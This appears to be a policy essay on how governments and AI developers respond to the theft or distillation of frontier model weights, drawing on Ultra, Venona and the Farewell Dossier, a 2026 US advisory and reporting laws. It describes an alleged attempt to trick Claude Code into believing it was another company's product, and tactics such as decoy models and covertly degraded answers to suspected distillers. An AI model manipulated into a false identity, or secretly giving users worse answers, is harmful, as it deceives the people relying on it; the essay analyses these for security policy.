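A warning can be shared with more people if it leaves out the evidence behind it. Since 2021 CISA, the American civilian cyber defence agency, has kept a public list of security flaws that attackers are known to exploit, with deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. It does not have to publish its evidence for each flaw. This works because federal agencies have to obey the list. A private hospital does not, and may well ignore an unexplained warning if acting on it would mean cancelling operations.

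A public accusation gives the most people a reason to act and can lead to sanctions. It also confirms to the rival that somebody has found out. The rival can then examine each detail its accuser disclosed and work out which office, message or machine it could have come from.

### Whether a burst of patches gives the secret away

Patches are hard to hide because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program and see what changed. If a rival has used its stolen model to find 20 flaws and is saving them for later, it will wonder why software makers fixed 12 of them in one month.

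How much the rival learns from such a burst depends on how often one would happen anyway. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that its victim knows about the theft. If a burst is twice as likely when the victim knows than when it doesn't, seeing one raises the rival's estimate only to 18%. If it is ten times as likely, the estimate rises to 53%.

Programmes like Project Glasswing bring the rival's estimate closer to the lower figure because they produce large batches of fixes even when there has been no theft. A state holding a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have expected many of the software flaws it could exploit to be fixed anyway. Developers that constantly scan important software therefore gain a second benefit, because their ordinary work hides a response to a theft.

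An unreleased model gives them no such cover. Nobody outside the developer is supposed to be scanning with it, so a wave of fixes that matches its findings would stand out. To avoid this, the developer could announce an early-access programme like Glasswing and let the patches appear to follow from that. It could also release the urgent fixes alongside others in the usual monthly update, though this would leave users exposed for up to a month longer.

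The order in which defenders fix flaws can also reveal that they have a source. If they fix flaws only in the power grid a week after the rival's staff discussed it, the rival will suspect that the discussion leaked. Fixing some flaws elsewhere at the same time makes the pattern less obvious but takes extra work.

Even a rival that correctly guesses its theft has been discovered may not find the source, because it can't easily rule out that the developer noticed a strange transfer in its own logs. But a rival that sees defenders fixing the software flaws it has saved has a reason to use the remaining ones at once, so defenders should have the most important fixes ready before they release any.

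### Ultra, Venona and the Farewell Dossier

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many messages that Germany and its allies had encrypted with machines such as Enigma. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra, and often learned from it when supply convoys would sail for North Africa. Before attacking a convoy, they normally sent a reconnaissance aircraft within sight of its crews, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found the convoy. Germany investigated Enigma's security several times but kept finding other explanations for its losses. The public did not learn the full story until the 1970s.

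The cover worked because an aircraft could have found the ships. For stolen weights, the best equivalent is a search of the developer's logs. An agency can ask a developer to examine a particular week, perhaps as part of a wider audit. If the search finds the transfer, everyone can act on the logs without mentioning the agency's source.

Venona shows how an agency can know who the spies are and be unable to prove it in court. From 1943 American codebreakers worked on wartime telegrams between Soviet intelligence officers and Moscow. The decoded parts pointed to many Soviet sources, including Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists who had worked at Los Alamos. Fuchs confessed, and a British court convicted him. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and prosecutors never charged him. In 1956 an FBI official, Alan Belmont, advised against using the telegrams in trials,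 because defence lawyers could object that they were hearsay and might demand that the codebreakers explain their incomplete translations and their methods. The American government kept Venona secret from the public until 1995, although Moscow had learned of it in the 1940s from its own agents.

A government that wants to try someone for stealing model weights needs evidence it is willing to show a jury, such as logs, seized drives or a confession. An intercepted message might be better evidence of the theft, but prosecutors can't use it if the government won't reveal it in court.

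The Farewell Dossier is a case of quietly exploiting knowledge of what a rival wants to steal. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB department that collected Western technology, began giving documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He handed over about 4,000 pages by most accounts, and France shared them with the United States. The documents showed what the Soviet Union had obtained and what it still wanted.

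Gus Weiss, an official on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed supplying the Soviet collectors with products that looked real but would fail later. According to *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), his article for the CIA's journal, altered computer chips reached Soviet military equipment, and a gas pipeline received flawed turbines. The plan let the KGB keep collecting, but the KGB could no longer trust what it obtained.

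The best-known story about the operation is disputed. In his 2004 book *At the Abyss*, Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, wrote that sabotaged software had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. Weiss's article doesn't mention an explosion, a former KGB officer denied that sabotage had caused one, and no independent evidence has confirmed Reed's account.

Soviet police arrested Vetrov in 1982 after he killed a man in a personal dispute. The authorities later discovered his spying and executed him. His exposure seems to have had nothing to do with how his intelligence was used.

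A developer that knows how a thief gets in could leave the route open and put a decoy model at the end of it, trained to give specific answers to secret questions so that it could be identified later. The decoy would have to be good enough to pass the thief's tests, and a model that good may still be dangerous. Any faults the developer builds in could also cause an accident that harms people outside the rival's government, so a decoy that contains only an identifying mark is easier to justify than one designed to fail.

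### What publicity can and can't achieve

In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study governments that know about a violation but hesitate to reveal it. They call this problem a disclosure dilemma. A government that shares its evidence may lose its source, but keeping quiet may let the violator continue. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can ease the dilemma if it can receive secret evidence, protect it and act on it. They examine this in nuclear weapons, trade disputes, war crimes and foreign investment.

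An early example of confidential disclosure comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. At a closed meeting in February 1993, its director showed the agency's board American satellite photographs of suspected North Korean waste sites. The board demanded an inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The disclosure persuaded the board but didn't get inspectors into the sites.

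AI has no inspectorate like the IAEA, so a government with evidence of stolen weights would have to decide for itself whom to show. It could share the evidence privately with a few allies whose cooperation it needs, for instance on chip exports. The weakness is that those allies would see only what the government chose to show them, as the IAEA did with satellite photographs.

Carnegie and Carson give another reason for silence in an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018). Publicising a violation can make other states think that violations are common, and so encourage them to commit their own. If a government publicly announced that one state had stolen a frontier model, every other state would also learn that it can be done.

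The most ambitious recent use of publicity came before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. From late 2021 the American and British governments repeatedly released intelligence about Russia's plans. They warned that Russia might attack with up to 175,000 troops and that it was preparing to stage an incident as a pretext. The United States also told the Russian leadership privately what it knew, by sending the director of the CIA to Moscow in November 2021.

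The disclosures did not stop Russia from invading, and Ofek Riemer's *The Limited Power of Public Disclosure* (2022) finds that they had little power to deter. Huw Dylan and Thomas Maguire, in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (2022), credit them with helping to build support for Ukraine and making Russia's pretexts harder to believe. These benefits are hard to measure, because the invasion itself would have united many of the same governments. The warnings also hurt the country they were meant to help. President Zelensky complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging Ukraine's economy.

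These disclosures had two advantages that a report of stolen weights would lack. Anyone could compare the claims with commercial satellite photographs of Russian troops near the border, and within months events proved the main warning right. Even with the photographs available, French and German officials doubted that an invasion was coming, partly because they remembered the claims about Iraq. Events may never confirm an accusation about a hidden copy, so the accuser would have to rely on its reputation or reveal more of its evidence.

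### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the American government tried to counter distillation by publicizing it. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) and accused them of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 and of making distillation the core of their development strategy. It did not claim that anyone had copied weights.

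The agencies were careful to write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness does not imply that the government ordered or paid for them, and "likely" means that it may not have known about them.

They were much more specific about the companies, listing the American models that each one had used and the skills it was after. They wrote that MiniMax had used Anthropic's Claude Code for its own programming and had tried to trick it into believing that it was a MiniMax product. But they did not say which findings came from the developers' logs and which from spying. This protects sources, since a company that reads about its own activity can attribute the findings to the logs.

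It also leaves outsiders unable to check much. At least one detail looks careless. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled a list of models "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The error doesn't undermine the general charge, but it is a reason not to treat every claim as established.

Anthropic had been more open about its methods. It traced Moonshot's campaign through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Disclosing this makes the accusation more convincing, but it also shows future distillers what to remove. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies found that operators now strip identifying information from their requests. Nobody has shown that they learned this from Anthropic, and it is an obvious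 precaution.

The agencies' advice resembles the Farewell operation. They told developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the stolen data would be worth less. As Help Net Security explains, a developer can limit how deeply the model reasons, vary how it reaches a correct answer, or make its style inconsistent. The developer can also send a suspected customer's questions to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model, since they might otherwise test the altered version unknowingly.

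Weiss's plan depended on the KGB not knowing about it, whereas anybody can read this advice. The agencies report that distillers have systems for checking whether a developer has tampered with its answers. Publication may still help by forcing distillers to check everything they collect. But honest customers could be wrongly suspected and get worse answers without knowing why, because one of the warning signs, continuous use, is also normal for a legitimate automated business.

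China rejected the accusation. Its embassy in Washington called it a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry, CNN reported. The next day, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and said the two countries should cooperate more on AI.

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on 23 September for a summit with President Trump. Some Americans had wanted Trump to object to distillation at the summit, but he said that he and Xi were content to "leave it exactly where it is" on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *What Donald Trump’s meeting with Xi Jinping has—and hasn’t—achieved* (2026). Asked about other Chinese activities, he added that if people say China spies on America, "we spy on them too." An official who later accused China of stealing weights would have to explain why this theft was different from other spying.

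CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Either government could use the channel to protest privately about stolen weights, but it is a poor place for secret evidence because anything said there reaches the other side.

Publicity has a weak record as a deterrent so far. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes an April 2026 memorandum in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of an industrial-scale distillation campaign. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the U.S. plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. He was probably right. The September advisory accuses Moonshot of taking data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic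 released in June. If that is correct, Moonshot was still distilling American models after the April accusation.

### When the law decides

A developer may not be free to keep a theft quiet. The next table compares the main reporting rules that could apply.

| Rule | Does it cover a theft in which nobody is hurt? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Generally no | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
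| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Generally no | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New York State |
| EU code of practice | Yes | 5 days after the developer becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| US rule for listed companies | Yes, if it matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it does | The public |

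The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or removal of the weights, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer would not have to report a state that copied its model and used it quietly for spying.

The 24-hour deadline does not close the gap. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and a theft of weights becomes such an incident only after someone has been hurt. A developer that knows a thief is about to attack a hospital might therefore have no duty to report under this definition. Another part of the law covers harm from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision and that causes over a billion dollars of damage, but the developer would still have to find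 out that its own model was responsible.

New York's law was nearly broader. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to report theft of weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. The reporting deadline would have run from when the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, so a secret briefing might have triggered it. Lawmakers then amended the law to resemble California's. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the amended trigger as unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the duty applies to developers of frontier models whatever their revenue. Lawmakers kept the 72-hour deadline, which is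 much shorter than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is the clearest of these rules on stolen weights. It gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories promise to report within five days a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and the code lists the removal of the model's weights as an example. A reasonable suspicion that the model is involved can be enough to require a report.

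The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, sets the rule for listed companies. The rule would cover Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind. The company would have to report the theft publicly, so the thief would also learn that the company knew. The attorney general can delay publication if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

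The California report stays out of public records, so it need not alert the rival, though it adds to the number of people who know. SB 53 also limits cover stories by barring a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The developer can leave sensitive details out of the documents it has to publish, but a public assurance that its weights are safe could break the law if its managers know they have been stolen.

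These duties can conflict with the secrecy of a briefing. An American official might tell two cleared managers at a developer about a theft and forbid them to repeat it, while the EU code gives the developer five days to report. Lawyers could argue over whether the developer "became aware" when those managers did. The agency can avoid some of this conflict by first prompting the developer to search its own logs. If the transfer shows up there, the developer can report what it found without mentioning the secret source. If it doesn't, the managers will know about a theft that the EU expects them to report and the United States has forbidden them to disclose.
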